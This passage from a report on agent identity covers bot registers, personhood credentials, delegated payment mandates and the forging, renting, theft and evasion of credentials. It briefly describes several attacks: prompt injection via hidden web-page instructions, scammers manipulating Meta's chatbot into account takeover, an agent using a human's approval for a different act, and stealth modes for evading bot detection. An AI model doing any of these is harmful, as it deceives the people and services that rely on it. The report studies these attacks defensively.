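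Cloudflare also records who can operate the bot. A "direct" bot sends requests only for its single operator. Tripbot would be an "intermediary", because the travel company runs the software but customers such as Ana start each action. A hotel might trust the company without trusting every customer, but the company's signature looks the same for all of them. If one customer used Tripbot to make hundreds of false bookings, the hotel would have to put up with them, ask the company to act, or block Tripbot for everybody. Cloudflare is experimenting with passing on information about the end user so that websites can respond to the right person.

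Registration puts a bot on Cloudflare's global allowlist, although each customer can still set its own rules for AI bots. Cloudflare removes services that break the policy, such as those whose traffic doesn't match their stated purpose. Removal affects an operator much more than a ban from one hotel, but a private company makes the decision, and the policy provides no compensation for anyone the bot has harmed. Another draft at the IETF proposes a common format for such registers, along with a "signature agent card" that describes an agent in standard fields. The registers would list the locations of operators' key lists, and websites would still fetch the keys from the operators.

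Eric Rescorla, one of the participants who objected in Montréal, has since proposed a register that hides the bot's name from the website. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) outlines the scheme. An organisation called an anchor checks each bot against a published policy, which might require the operator to be a registered company or to pay $100. The bot then gives the website a zero-knowledge proof that it has passed, together with a tag that stops it from using the same approval twice in one period. In return, it gets a credential with a usage limit. The website learns which anchor approved the bot but not which bot it is.

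This is much like a personhood credential, but for an approved bot instead of a person. It similarly lets the hotel limit each bot's requests without tracking the bot or favouring one company's bot over another's. The hotel can't ban a particular bot or audit what it has done, but it could refuse every bot from the same anchor or rely on the anchor to deal with the culprit. The limits also depend on registration being difficult or expensive enough to stop an operator from collecting many credentials. Rescorla and Barnes describe the work as an early draft that has not yet had much security analysis.

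None of these registers settles who is legally responsible for an agent. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, call this the "legal attribution gap". Existing protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is responsible for it or whether whoever gave the permission had the right to. In the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which they proposed in November 2026, an independent register would record each AI system as a legal object and link it to at least one identified legal person (a human or an organisation), much as a vehicle register records who keeps each car. The AI itself would not become a legal person.

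Each entry would come with rules that software can apply, which Blycha and colleagues call smart legal instruments. Before the agent acted, the software would check the act against these rules and the legislation and court decisions then in force. Organisations would deal only with registered agents, and withdrawing an agent's authority would serve as a legal "kill switch".

A hotel that accepted only registered agents would know whom to sue. But the proposal needs far more cooperation than Cloudflare's directory, because governments would have to set up the register and businesses would have to turn away unregistered agents. The open questions Blycha and colleagues list include the register's governance, its basis in legislation and practical testing. They also list participants outside the framework among its limits. MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator would have had little reason to register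 unless GitHub had refused unregistered agents.

Decentralised identifiers don't need a central registrar. The holder creates the identifier and controls it with a secret key, and a public record, often on a blockchain, shows which public key belongs to it. Other organisations can then sign statements about the holder, called verifiable credentials. For instance, a chamber of commerce might certify that an identifier belongs to a particular travel company. *Proof-of-Agentness* gives AgentDID as an example of a system that uses both identifiers and credentials for AI agents. No single company can remove an agent from such a system, but anyone can create many identifiers. An identifier without credentials shows only that the same key holder has returned. If something went wrong, the hotel would depend on whoever had signed the credentials and on how carefully they had checked.

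### What counts as one agent

Aircraft registers work partly because it is obvious what counts as one aircraft. Software is easier to copy, divide and combine, and Chan and colleagues describe cases where it is hard to say what counts as one instance.

If Ana saves her Tripbot session and reopens it a week later, they suggest keeping the same ID, because any earlier problems are still relevant. If she goes back to an earlier point and asks for a different answer, the session splits into two histories. One Tripbot might book the room while the other argues with the hotel about its prices. Neither is responsible for what the other does after the split, so each should have its own ID, linked to the original session.

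Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples, can change how Tripbot behaves in every later session. A fine-tuned Tripbot should therefore get a new system identifier that links to the old one. The system identifier should also change if the travel company replaces the underlying model, even if the name and logo stay the same.

Assigning an ID is harder when a user builds an agent that sends some questions to one company's model and some to another's, then merges the answers. If a deployer provides the merging software, the deployer can give the combined agent its own ID and link it to the parts. If the merging happens on the user's computer, each company sees only its own part and can't tell that the combined agent exists. Each of MJ Rathbun's model providers could have issued an ID only for its own sessions, not for the agent as a whole.

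Users can also break the links deliberately. A user whose agent has a record of incidents can copy its session history into a new session and get an ID with no recorded incidents. The deployer could look for such copies by comparing what users type in different sessions, but this would be intrusive, and Chan and colleagues think it may be justified only where the stakes are high.

Web Bot Auth mostly avoids these questions because it identifies whoever holds the keys. One location may stand for millions of Tripbot sessions, and one operator may set up hundreds of locations. Instance IDs are more precise but no better for counting participants. A thousand correctly issued IDs could belong to a thousand customers or to one customer with a thousand sessions. To limit each person to two rooms during a festival, the hotel would have to count the principals behind the agents.

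## How an agent can prove that a person authorised it

Neither scheme alone would show the hotel that Ana wanted the room. Her personhood credential contains no information about Tripbot, and the travel company's signature looks the same for every customer. Delegation connects the two by having a principal grant an agent limited authority that can be verified and revoked. Some designs show only that a real person is behind an agent, while others tie the agent to an account and list what it may do.

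### Agents backed by an unnamed person

Adler and colleagues suggest delegation as a defence against agents that admit to being AI but claim to act for a user who doesn't exist. They imagine a marketplace called TradeHub, where AI assistants post listings, negotiate and arrange meetings for their users. TradeHub wants to know that each assistant has a real user, but its users don't want to go through an identity check to post a classified ad.

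With a personhood credential, Ana could vouch for her assistant without giving her name. If the assistant cheated a buyer and Ana did nothing about it, TradeHub could temporarily suspend her, so she couldn't vouch for any assistant there during that time. This is a stronger sanction than banning the assistant, because she could replace the software in minutes but couldn't easily get another credential.

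TradeHub could also tell when several agents have the same principal. Adler and colleagues give the example of a buyer who uses several personas to make very low offers, to make the seller undervalue the item. If the agents making these offers were all linked to one unnamed person, the site could treat them as one buyer. A cheated seller who wanted to sue would still need the buyer's name, which the credential doesn't provide.

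World released a toolkit based on this idea, AgentKit, in beta on 17 March 2026, according to ForkLog. It lets verified people delegate their World ID to agents, as The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* explains. Two services that accept it have published instructions: Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity* covers remote browsers, and Exa's *What is AgentKit?* covers a search engine for software. If Ana's agent used Exa, the process would go as follows:

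1. Ana verifies herself at an Orb.
2. She registers her agent's wallet in AgentBook, a register on World's blockchain. The wallet has a secret key with which the agent can sign messages and make payments.
3. The agent asks Exa for a search. Exa replies with a request for payment and a message to sign, and the agent signs it.
4. Exa checks the signature and looks up the wallet in AgentBook, which gives it an anonymous number for the human behind the agent.
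5. Exa checks how many free searches that human has had this month, and either answers or asks for payment.

Each person gets 100 free searches a month, shared among all their agents. An unregistered agent can still pay for its searches. Browserbase gives paying agents with a valid proof a browser that bot-detection companies recognise, and gives other paying agents an ordinary one. Both services give agents a discount or an upgrade for proving human backing, but don't require it.

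AgentKit can therefore count the people behind agents, which an instance ID can't do. But neither service checks what Ana asked her agent to do, and any program with the wallet's secret key would pass the same test. In October 2026, World outlined possible further checks for agents that act on a person's behalf, according to EconoTimes. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World also launched tools for banks that month. These combine agent verification with liveness checks, which test whether a live person is in front of the camera.

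### Grants that list an agent's powers

Login systems already let people give software limited access to their accounts. The OAuth standard, for example, lets a calendar app read a user's flight bookings. The user approves the request at the airline, and the app doesn't get the password. OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth, is the standard behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". A login provider checks the user's identity and gives the website a signed token that confirms it.

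South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, extend these standards to AI agents. The team drew on both of the earlier proposals: South had worked on personhood credentials and Alan Chan on agent IDs. Ana would log in to her provider, register Tripbot there and then issue a grant. The hotel would check three tokens:

- The user's ID token identifies Ana, as in an ordinary login.
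- The agent-ID token identifies Tripbot and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token contains the grant. It refers to the other two tokens by their hashes, so nobody can attach Ana's grant to a different agent. It should also include an expiry time or a web address where the hotel can check whether Ana has revoked the grant. Ana signs it.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a similar proposal, includes a sample token for an email assistant. The token names the model, the company that provides it, the user who delegated the task and the purpose. It allows the assistant to read email, draft replies and view a calendar, but not to send email. The token expires after 24 hours.

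Describing an agent's limitations can also prevent mistakes. South and colleagues imagine a text-only agent that logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it all the patient's records, including a video assessment that it can't process. The agent produces a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks the standard warning at the end. If the portal had received notice that the agent couldn't process video, it could have requested a human review.

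Writing down what an agent may do is harder. Ana might tell Tripbot to find "somewhere nice, not too expensive", but the hotel's software can't enforce that. South and colleagues recommend formal rules about the resources an agent can use, such as particular folders, websites or amounts of money. An AI model can translate the user's words into these rules, and once the user approves them, ordinary software enforces them. A hidden command on a web page might still mislead Tripbot into choosing a bad room, but it couldn't raise Tripbot's spending limit.

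This protection depends on the user noticing errors in the translation. Long rules are hard to check, and people who receive too many approval requests start to accept them without reading them. An attacker might also manipulate the model while it is writing the rules. South and colleagues therefore don't consider instructions in ordinary language reliable enough to be the only safeguard.

### One booking from start to finish

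The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in September 2025, applies this approach to purchases using signed grants called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Each starts as an "open" mandate that sets conditions for a future purchase, and leads to a "closed" one for a particular purchase.

Suppose Ana wants a room for a festival weekend, but the two hotels she likes are full. She asks Tripbot to book a double room at either hotel if one becomes free by six o'clock on Thursday evening, for no more than €150. Under the rules in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the booking could go like this:

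1. Tripbot draws up two open mandates. The checkout mandate lists the two hotels and the rooms Ana would accept. The payment mandate sets the €150 limit and names her card. Both include the expiry time and Tripbot's public key, so someone who copied them couldn't use them without Tripbot's secret key.
2. Ana reviews the mandates on a screen run by ordinary software, not by an AI model. She approves them with her fingerprint, and the software signs them. She can then go offline.
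3. On Wednesday, one of the hotels has a cancellation. It sends Tripbot a signed offer of the room for €140. Tripbot creates two closed mandates that contain a hash of this offer, and signs them with its own key.
4. Tripbot sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, which is the company that supplies Ana's payment details. The company checks the signatures and the limit, then issues a payment token for this booking.
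5. Tripbot sends the token and the checkout mandates to the hotel. The hotel checks that the hash matches its offer and that both the hotel and the room are on Ana's list. Its payment processor checks that the token is for this booking.
6. The processor takes the payment, and the hotel and the processor issue signed receipts.

If the hotel had asked for €160, the credential provider would have refused at step 4. If anyone had altered the offer after Tripbot signed, the hashes would no longer have matched. The hotel can also require Ana to come back and approve the purchase herself.

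The signature on Ana's mandates may not be her own, because AP2 also allows the agent's provider to sign them with its own key after she approves them. The hotel then has evidence that the travel company vouches for her approval, which is weaker than a signature from a key that only she controls.

Suppose a friend offers Ana a spare room on Tuesday and she no longer needs the hotel. In the design by South and colleagues, she could revoke the grant, and the hotel would find this out when it checked the web address in the delegation token. If the hotel instead relied on an answer saved on Monday, it would still accept the booking. Revoking the grant after Wednesday's booking would stop Tripbot from making another booking but wouldn't cancel the room.

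An expiry time needs no such check, because the hotel can read it in the grant. AP2's documentation recommends the shortest expiry that gives the agent enough time for its task, and its sample mandate for a pair of trainers lasts one hour. An hour would be too short for Ana, who has to wait several days for a cancellation. The longer she lets Tripbot wait, the more she depends on being able to revoke the grant.

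The companies involved don't all need the same information, so Tripbot shows each of them only the conditions it has to check:

| Party | What it learns | What it needn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel | The room, the price and the fact that Ana's grant covers them | Her €150 limit and the other hotel on her list |
| Credential provider | Her account, her payment limit, the hotel's name and the price | Which room Tripbot booked |
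| Investigator with all the mandates and receipts | What Ana approved, what Tripbot bought and what each company accepted | Why Tripbot chose that room |

The separation is weaker if one company has several roles. For example, a hotel that processed its own payments might also see Ana's limit. The investigator can match the checkout records to the payment records because both contain a hash of the same offer, but has to obtain them first. The hotel or Tripbot may have the checkout records, and the payment companies or Tripbot may have the payment records. AP2 has no rules on how long they must keep the records or how an investigator can get them.

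### Unnamed humans and named accounts

Version 0.2 of AP2, which added purchases made while the user is away, came out on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in without passwords. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says that Mastercard has contributed a related system, Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. AP2 sets out how a user's permission passes between the companies in a purchase, and Verifiable Intent turns that permission into evidence that a shop or card issuer can check for itself. The alliance's working groups are turning the two into common standards.

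Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, focuses on the agent's visit to the shop. It uses signed web requests like those in Web Bot Auth, so that a shop can recognise an agent that Visa has approved. The agent can also send information that helps the shop recognise a returning customer.

A card account usually leads to a customer whose name the bank knows, and the mandates in these payment schemes show what that customer approved. But an account is a poor way to count people, because one person can have several cards and a family can share one. AgentKit can count people, but it doesn't give a service the person's name or a record of what they wanted. The payment schemes apply only when somebody pays. MJ Rathbun submitted code for free, so no payment mandate would have connected its operator to the submission.

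### When one agent passes work to another

Suppose Tripbot leaves the payment to a second agent, Paybot, run by another company. Paybot should get no more authority than Tripbot has, so it must not spend more than €150, pay a different hotel or act after Thursday evening. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) call this scope attenuation in *AI Identity*, meaning that each handover must narrow the set of permitted actions. They found that OAuth works well for a single handover but that no deployed standard lets a service check a longer chain. The current version of AP2 also doesn't cover delegation between agents.

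A chain of grants can allow spending over the budget even if no grant is wider than the one before it. If Tripbot gave two sub-agents a limit of €150 each, neither would have more authority than Tripbot, but together they could spend €300. To prevent this, Tripbot would have to divide the €150 between them, or every payment would have to go through someone who kept a running total. Similarly, if Ana revokes Tripbot's grant, Paybot's grant should end too, but the hotel will know this only if it checks the whole chain.

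South and colleagues suggest that the second agent send back a formal version of the limits as it understands them. The user or the first agent approves this version, and the second agent later provides a receipt for what it did. Approval by the first agent is more convenient, but Ana then relies on one AI system to catch another's mistakes.

Each company also tends to record only its own part of such a chain. The travel company has a record of Ana's request, Paybot's company has an instruction from Tripbot, and the hotel has a payment from Paybot. To trace a false booking back to Ana, the hotel would need help from both of the other companies. A delegation token can include the address of an audit log, which would make the booking easier to trace if the companies kept the logs and let the hotel see them.

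### Agents that belong to companies

Many agents act for an organisation, which has no personhood credential. An employee could use their own credential to vouch for the organisation's agents, but if a service suspended the person behind an agent, it would suspend that employee, perhaps for somebody else's decision. The organisation would need another employee to vouch for its agents when that one left. The credential also wouldn't show that the employee was allowed to spend the organisation's money.

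In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) propose a payment system for AI agents that their employer, ChainIT, is developing. They point out that a finance director's login can remain valid after the company has changed what the director may approve. In their design, the company keeps an up-to-date record of who may do what, and an agent can only be given authority that the record allows. The system checks the agent's authority again just before each payment. If a payment would go to someone new or exceed the agent's limit, a person with the necessary authority has to approve that exact payment biometrically.

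Few organisations track their agents this carefully. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, access codes that several programs can use. The rest let agents use people's credentials. If ten agents share a key and one of them deletes a customer's order, the company can't tell from the key alone which agent did it.

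### Valid grants and unwanted acts

An agent can also do something its principal didn't want while staying within its grant. If Tripbot booked Ana a €149 room above a nightclub, every signature and check would still pass. Otsuka and colleagues list five gaps that neither current technology nor regulation closes, and one of them is checking that an act matches what the principal meant. Formal limits reduce the possible damage, but they can't show whether Tripbot made a sensible choice within them.

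Spending limits can fail too, if two requests arrive at once. Suppose Ana has given Tripbot a budget of €300, and it requests two payments of €200 at the same moment. If the payment company checks both before recording either, it sees €300 available each time and approves €400 in total. Blackburn and colleagues would prevent this by making the first check also reserve the money, so only €100 is available at the second.

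AP2 deals with repeated use partly by forbidding the agent to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. This rule is a weak safeguard by itself, since AP2's documentation treats an AI agent as a potential attacker. When a budget covers several purchases, whoever checks the mandate has to track its earlier uses.

These limits work only where a service checks them. If GitHub had required a grant, the grant could have restricted what MJ Rathbun did there, but it would have had no effect on a blog whose host didn't require one.

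### Why a service might want both

A grant shows that somebody authorised an agent, but it may identify that person only by an email account. One person could open a thousand accounts and issue a valid grant from each. A personhood credential would limit how many principals that person could pretend to be, while the grants would show what each agent was allowed to do. South and colleagues suggest using both, so that online spaces meant for humans could also admit agents that act for verified people.

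The festival hotel could use this combination to limit each guest to two rooms. Ana's phone would calculate her tag for the hotel and attach it to Tripbot's grant. If she sent a second agent, it would carry the same tag, and the hotel would count both agents' bookings towards her two rooms. The tools for this already overlap, since AgentKit and AP2 can both work with x402, a payment protocol from Coinbase and Cloudflare.

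The usefulness of the combination depends on the setting in which the agents interact. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings. In the simplest, one organisation governs all the agents. It can set their permissions and switch them off, so it has little need for personhood credentials. In a shared marketplace, several organisations agree on rules, and the operator could require a valid grant for entry.

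On the open internet, agents interact with unknown parties and no central authority governs them. Reid and colleagues expect failures there to occur across whole populations of agents, and expect the controls to depend on public infrastructure that no single organisation can provide. They list agent identity standards among the parts still missing. Personhood credentials and agent identification complement each other most in this setting. A limit on credentials is needed to keep one person from appearing as many principals, each with properly authorised agents. A service also needs a visible link from each agent to its principal, because even after verifying a million unique people, it can't otherwise tell which of them is behind a particular agent's act.

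## Forging, renting and evading each kind of credential

An attacker can get a credential dishonestly, take over one that somebody else got honestly, or do without one. The cases known so far involved issuers that did not count carefully, people who sold their accounts, and developers who left keys where thieves could find them, and none required breaking the cryptography.

### Getting a credential dishonestly

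Humanity Protocol, a palm-scanning competitor of World, shows how an issuer can overstate how many people it has enrolled. In June 2025 its founder, Terrance Kwok, said in a leaked conversation that the network had created nine million "Human IDs", but that many were bots and the number of verified people was approaching one million. He then confirmed that the verified total was just under one million, according to DL News' *Humanity Protocol token plummets*. At the time, the company's website advertised more than six million Human IDs.

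The bots got Human IDs without fooling the palm scanner, because anyone could create an ID by linking a cryptocurrency wallet and social media accounts. The scan was required only to claim rewards. The company's plan to give away 1.2 billion tokens attracted people who created IDs in bulk. The other eight million IDs weren't necessarily all bots, and DL News corrected an early version of its article that had said they were. But a service that accepted any Human ID would have had no evidence of a unique person behind eight out of nine of them. Similarly, fewer than half of World's IDs in April 2025 belonged to people who had visited an Orb.

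Fraudsters can also try to pass the real check. DiResta expects them to use document fraud and synthetic identities, which they build up over time to resemble real people. Checking a passport's chip catches a faked picture of a passport, but not a genuine passport issued to someone who lied about their identity.

The issuer's own computers are another target. In June 2026, thieves stole private keys from Humanity Protocol and used them to create 300 million new tokens. According to Biometric Update's *Humanity Protocol key storage error, malware infection lead to massive token breach*, malware had infected a developer's computer that held backups of seven keys. Humanity Protocol put the thieves' proceeds at more than $21 million. A Korean outlet reported that people could also spoof the biometric check, but gave no evidence. The keys controlled money, not Human IDs. However, an issuer of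 personhood credentials also has to protect keys or lists, and a thief who controlled them could enrol people who don't exist.

Operators have less need to forge agent identifiers because they can create as many as they like. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent on a blockchain partly by its identifier and keys, so an operator can create another agent in moments, whereas a person has only one pair of irises to register.

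An operator can also describe its agent falsely. Google's A2A protocol, which lets agents find and contact each other, uses "agent cards" that list an agent's name, skills and login requirements. The operator can sign the card to show that nobody has altered it, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that no third party verifies its contents. On a marketplace where AI agents hire people, one account with the display name "Claude" asked workers for photographs that recorded their location. The account had connected through a protocol built for AI tools, but anyone could have chosen that name. People can also pose as agents, since checking a name or key doesn't show whether an AI is using it.

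### Selling a verified account

A buyer can avoid an issuer's checks by paying someone else to pass them. This happened to World before it launched its token. In May 2023 the Chinese news site BlockBeats reported that people in China, where nobody could yet sign up, were buying iris scans from Cambodia and Africa for as little as $30. A spokesperson acknowledged "a few hundred instances" in The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023). In these cases, people had accepted money or other incentives to enrol, and their World IDs had gone to somebody else's app. The enrolments passed the Orb's checks because each scan was of a real person who had not enrolled before.

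Neither figure measures the trade well. The $30 was a reported price, and Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* noted that BlockBeats had not made clear whether the scans were genuine or had worked. The few hundred cases were only those the company had detected, about one in every few thousand of the 1.7 million sign-ups at that point.

World changed its in-person sign-up process and replaced fixed QR codes with changing ones. It also let people reclaim their World ID by rescanning at an Orb. This makes buying an ID risky, because the seller can keep the money and take the ID back. The risk is lower if the seller doesn't want the ID back or no longer lives near an Orb. World conceded that such measures don't fully prevent collusion between buyers and sellers.

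Some evidence suggests that the trade has continued. *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water* (Basu, 2026) reported that in April 2026 ZachXBT, who investigates cryptocurrency fraud, alleged that World had a black market in verified accounts. The news site CoinGape described a screenshot from ZachXBT that showed accounts on sale from $0.50 each. The screenshot doesn't establish that the price of an Orb credential had fallen from $30 to $0.50, because an advertisement doesn't prove a sale and "verified" may not have meant an Orb scan, which many World IDs have never had.

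Sellers of personhood credentials could use marketplaces that already exist for other accounts. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2025) identified 38,253 accounts advertised for sale between February and June 2024 on X, Instagram, Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. DiResta expects "mule" accounts like those used in bank fraud, with owners selling or renting out access. Renting may appeal to more people than selling, because the owner gets the account back.

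### Handing the account to an agent

A person can also let an agent use their account without selling anything, as Ana would if she had an agent write all her forum posts. When she signed up, the forum checked that a valid credential had produced a tag it hadn't seen before, and that remains true after the agent takes over. Better scanners or stronger cryptography wouldn't prevent this, because Ana hasn't forged anything.

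Some designers accept this. *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes a system in which a person vouches for every program that visits a website. Each person gets a fixed number of identities, *k*, per site in each period, and may let software use them. A program therefore can't have more identities than the person behind it. The paper acknowledges that this limit puts a price on renting but doesn't prevent it. A draft that a developer at Tools for Humanity submitted to the IETF in August 2026 takes a similar approach. Within a group of services that agree to count people together, each person would have one handle covering all their accounts, devices and agents. A forum using it could count Ana and her three agents as one participant, but it couldn't tell which of the four had written a post.

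The alternative is to require a human to approve each important act. World offers a package that makes an agent wait for a World ID proof before it acts. But *I-HITL* (2026) points out that the World app shows the user a description written by the agent, and the proof isn't tied to that description. An agent could ask Ana to approve one thing and use her approval for another. *I-HITL* would instead tie each approval to the exact message she saw. Its stronger version is meant to work even if she tries to delegate approval to her agent, though neither design can make her read the message carefully.

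When a website requires a live human, someone may hire a person to meet the requirement. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found four advertisements for people to stand in for somebody else's professional identity. One offered a native English speaker 30 hours of work at $60 an hour to attend all the job interviews and daily team meetings under another person's profile. A related advertisement attracted 72 applicants. Such a stand-in is a real, unique person who could present their own valid personhood credential, so the employer would need to check their legal identity to discover the deception.

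### What 1,000 accounts would cost

At $30 per credential and one account per credential, 1,000 accounts on one website would cost $30,000. The table compares this cost with that of other things a buyer might want, at both reported prices.

| What the buyer wants | Credentials needed | Cost at $30 each | Cost at $0.50 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account on one site | 1 | $30 | $0.50 |
| One account on each of 1,000 sites | 1 | $30 | $0.50 |
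| 1,000 accounts on one site | 1,000 | $30,000 | $500 |
| 18 million comments in one public consultation | 18 million | $540 million | $9 million |

The second row costs no more than the first because a credential produces a different tag at every site, so it can open one account on each. *Identity Amortization* (2026) studies this kind of problem, in which an attacker shares resources among fake identities and so pays less for each additional one. Someone who bought 1,000 credentials and used them on 50 sites would have 50,000 accounts for 60 cents each. The attack would be cheaper still on a site that allowed three accounts per credential, since 334 credentials would be enough for 1,000 accounts.

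A price of $30 would deter most spam. An advertiser of fake pills who expects to earn $2 from an account before the site closes it would lose $28 each time. If the site required only an email address, the advertiser could replace each closed account for almost nothing. The price would also make a flood of comments like the one on net neutrality impractical. Besides spending $540 million, the buyer would need about as many credentials as World had issued through its Orbs worldwide by June 2026, and sellers would surely raise their prices long before the buyer had enough.

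A price of $30 per credential would not deter a fraudster who expects to make thousands of dollars from a single victim. A company that wanted 1,000 favourable reviews, or a political group that wanted to swing a close online vote, might also consider $30,000 a reasonable expense. At 50 cents each, almost anyone could afford 1,000 credentials. The protection therefore depends on a market price that the issuer doesn't control.

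How long a purchased credential keeps working also matters. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes the cost of getting into a system from the cost of keeping influence there, and notes that proof of personhood addresses only the first. If the site never catches the 1,000 accounts, their owner pays once and can use them for years. If credentials expired every year, the owner would have to pay the $30,000 annually and get the sellers to cooperate again each time. The paper adds that guarantees based on credentials such as World ID hold only to the extent that people can't resell or share the credentials and agents can't generate them.

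### Stolen keys and cloned agents

Credentials can also be stolen without the holder's cooperation, for example through recovery procedures, which exist to give access to somebody who can't log in normally. DiResta describes how scammers got Meta's AI chatbot to add their email addresses to other people's accounts, then reset the passwords. An issuer that made recovery easy for users who had lost their phones could have the same problem. Requiring another iris scan prevents this particular trick but is much less convenient.

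Copying a stolen credential helps a thief much less in a personhood scheme than in an agent scheme. If someone stole Ana's secret and put it on 500 computers, each computer would produce the same tag, 7f3a, at the forum, so the forum would still allow only one account. The thief could still lock Ana out or post in her name.

Nothing similar limits the copies of an agent. The travel company might run 500 copies of Tripbot that sign their requests with one key. Otsuka and colleagues explain that anyone can copy a model, a program or an access key indefinitely, with no cryptographic difference between the original and the copies. If a thief obtained the key and ran a 501st copy, the hotel would attribute its requests to the travel company. The company would still have the key, so it might notice the theft only when complaints arrived. Replacing the key would then interrupt all 500 legitimate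 copies until they had the new one.

Operators can reduce this risk by tying an access token to a secret key, as AP2 does with its mandates, so that a stolen token is useless without the key. They can also keep the keys in a separate vault that makes requests for the agent, so that an attacker who breaks into the agent finds no keys to copy. The SPIRE system checks which program is running and on which machine before it issues a short-lived certificate, so each running copy can have its own certificate. But Otsuka and colleagues conclude that only a link to particular hardware can enforce a rule of one agent per credential.

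An attacker may not need the key. Hidden instructions on a web page can redirect a genuine agent, which will keep signing its requests correctly. The hotel then has the same problem as the forum that accepted Ana's account, because the credential is valid but somebody else is in control.

### Agents that look like ordinary visitors

An operator can avoid all these checks by not identifying the agent. If the agent runs in an ordinary browser on the user's own computer, its traffic looks much like the user's.

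Websites can also recognise visitors from less obvious technical and behavioural signs, such as the encryption options their browser offers, the size of their screen or the rhythm of their typing. This technique, called fingerprinting, needs no cooperation from the agent, but it also makes people easier to track. Three studies tested it on AI agents in 2026: *FP-Agent*, *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues) and *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues). Some of their results are F1 scores, which combine the share of a type of visitor that a detector catches with the share of its identifications that are correct. A perfect score is 100%.

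| Study | Agents tested | Human comparison | Best result | Did any agents try to hide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Six, with 30 runs each | 30 people using a researcher's laptop | 100% accuracy | No |
| *FP-Agent* | Seven, with 1,000 runs each | 56 students using their own computers | F1 score of 100% | No |
| Fayolle and colleagues | Six, along with simpler bots, in 1,449 visits | Visits from the researchers' two computers | 99.3% accuracy | Yes, using built-in stealth modes |

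Kang and colleagues built a seven-page website where visitors had to complete tasks such as submitting an email address or finding a button that appeared only when the mouse passed over a panel. They recorded request timing, details of the encrypted connection, the information the browser sent about itself, and every click, keystroke and mouse movement. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents had nearly identical connections, but their mouse and keyboard patterns differed. A classifier given all the data identified every agent and human correctly. Three traditional crawlers, which collect web pages automatically, produced no mouse or keyboard data. The researchers left them out of the combined test, but connection details alone identified them every time.

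The perfect score came from complete visits. After only three requests, the classifier's F1 score was just over 60%. A detector would score 60% if it caught 60% of ChatGPT's visits and was right 60% of the time when it named ChatGPT. That might be enough for a website to watch a visitor more closely, but not to ban them. A site that wants to protect its articles from copying may have to decide whether to block an agent after about three requests, before it has read much.

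Some of the accuracy may also come from the test itself. All the human visits came from one laptop, so the connection data didn't capture how much people's devices vary. Four of the six agents skipped the last task in every run, and the classifier's data included which pages each visitor opened. Kang and colleagues removed many details that might reveal the source of a visit and still got a perfect score, thanks to the behavioural data. They didn't test agents that imitate people. They estimated that the connection details would be the hardest part to fake, and acknowledged that their method couldn't identify an agent that imitated a person perfectly.

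*FP-Agent* tested whether such results carry over to new tasks. Its agents and students booked flights, shopped and wrote forum posts on a test site. The agents were recognisable because they pasted text, pressed keys a few thousandths of a second apart, or made the pointer jump straight to a button. When the researchers trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, the F1 score for behaviour alone fell from nearly 100% to between 63% and 80%. Adding browser details raised it to at least 93%.

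None of these agents was trying to escape detection, but their behaviour could change easily. Claude normally filled in text boxes all at once. When the prompt asked it to type, it produced individual keystrokes, but still far faster than a person. *FP-Agent* also tested Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI bots. They fully blocked only Manus out of the seven agents, probably because it identifies itself.

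Fayolle and colleagues tested whether agents could hide by setting up nine websites with different defences, including CAPTCHAs and Cloudflare's tools, and turning on the stealth modes that some agents offer. These modes often backfired. For example, Google's reCAPTCHA admitted the ordinary versions of Crawl4AI and Browser Use but blocked the stealth versions. Crawl4AI's stealth mode changed some browser details without changing others to match, which produced combinations that real browsers rarely have. Browser Use's stealth mode sent traffic through data centres with a poor reputation.

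Two agents passed every defence without a special stealth mode: OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun, and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. Both ran on the researchers' own computers, which gave them an ordinary browser and a reputable internet address. Agents like these were the hardest to tell from people by their connections, and only browser details distinguished them reliably. Fayolle and colleagues could identify all the agents in their own analysis, including those that passed the defences. But their human visits came from only two Linux computers, and ready-made stealth modes are a weaker test than a skilled operator who studies a detector and adjusts.

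Even a very accurate detector makes many mistakes on a busy website. A detector that stayed 99.3% accurate on a site with 100,000 human visitors a day would misclassify about 700 of them. Real visitors also use a far wider range of devices, and some paste text or navigate without a mouse.

### What a missing credential means

A forum that requires a personhood credential can refuse any visitor without one, so it doesn't have to work out whether the visitor is a bot or a person who objects to iris scans. An agent without a credential gains nothing by pretending to be human, since a human without one wouldn't get in either.

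The same rule doesn't work for agent IDs. People don't have them, so a hotel that refused every visitor without one would lose nearly all its human customers. If it admits visitors without an ID, it also admits any agent that looks like a person. The hotel can reward agents that identify themselves, perhaps with faster access, but it can exclude the rest only if it can detect them some other way. Fingerprinting provides evidence that a visitor is an agent, but operators can work to defeat it.

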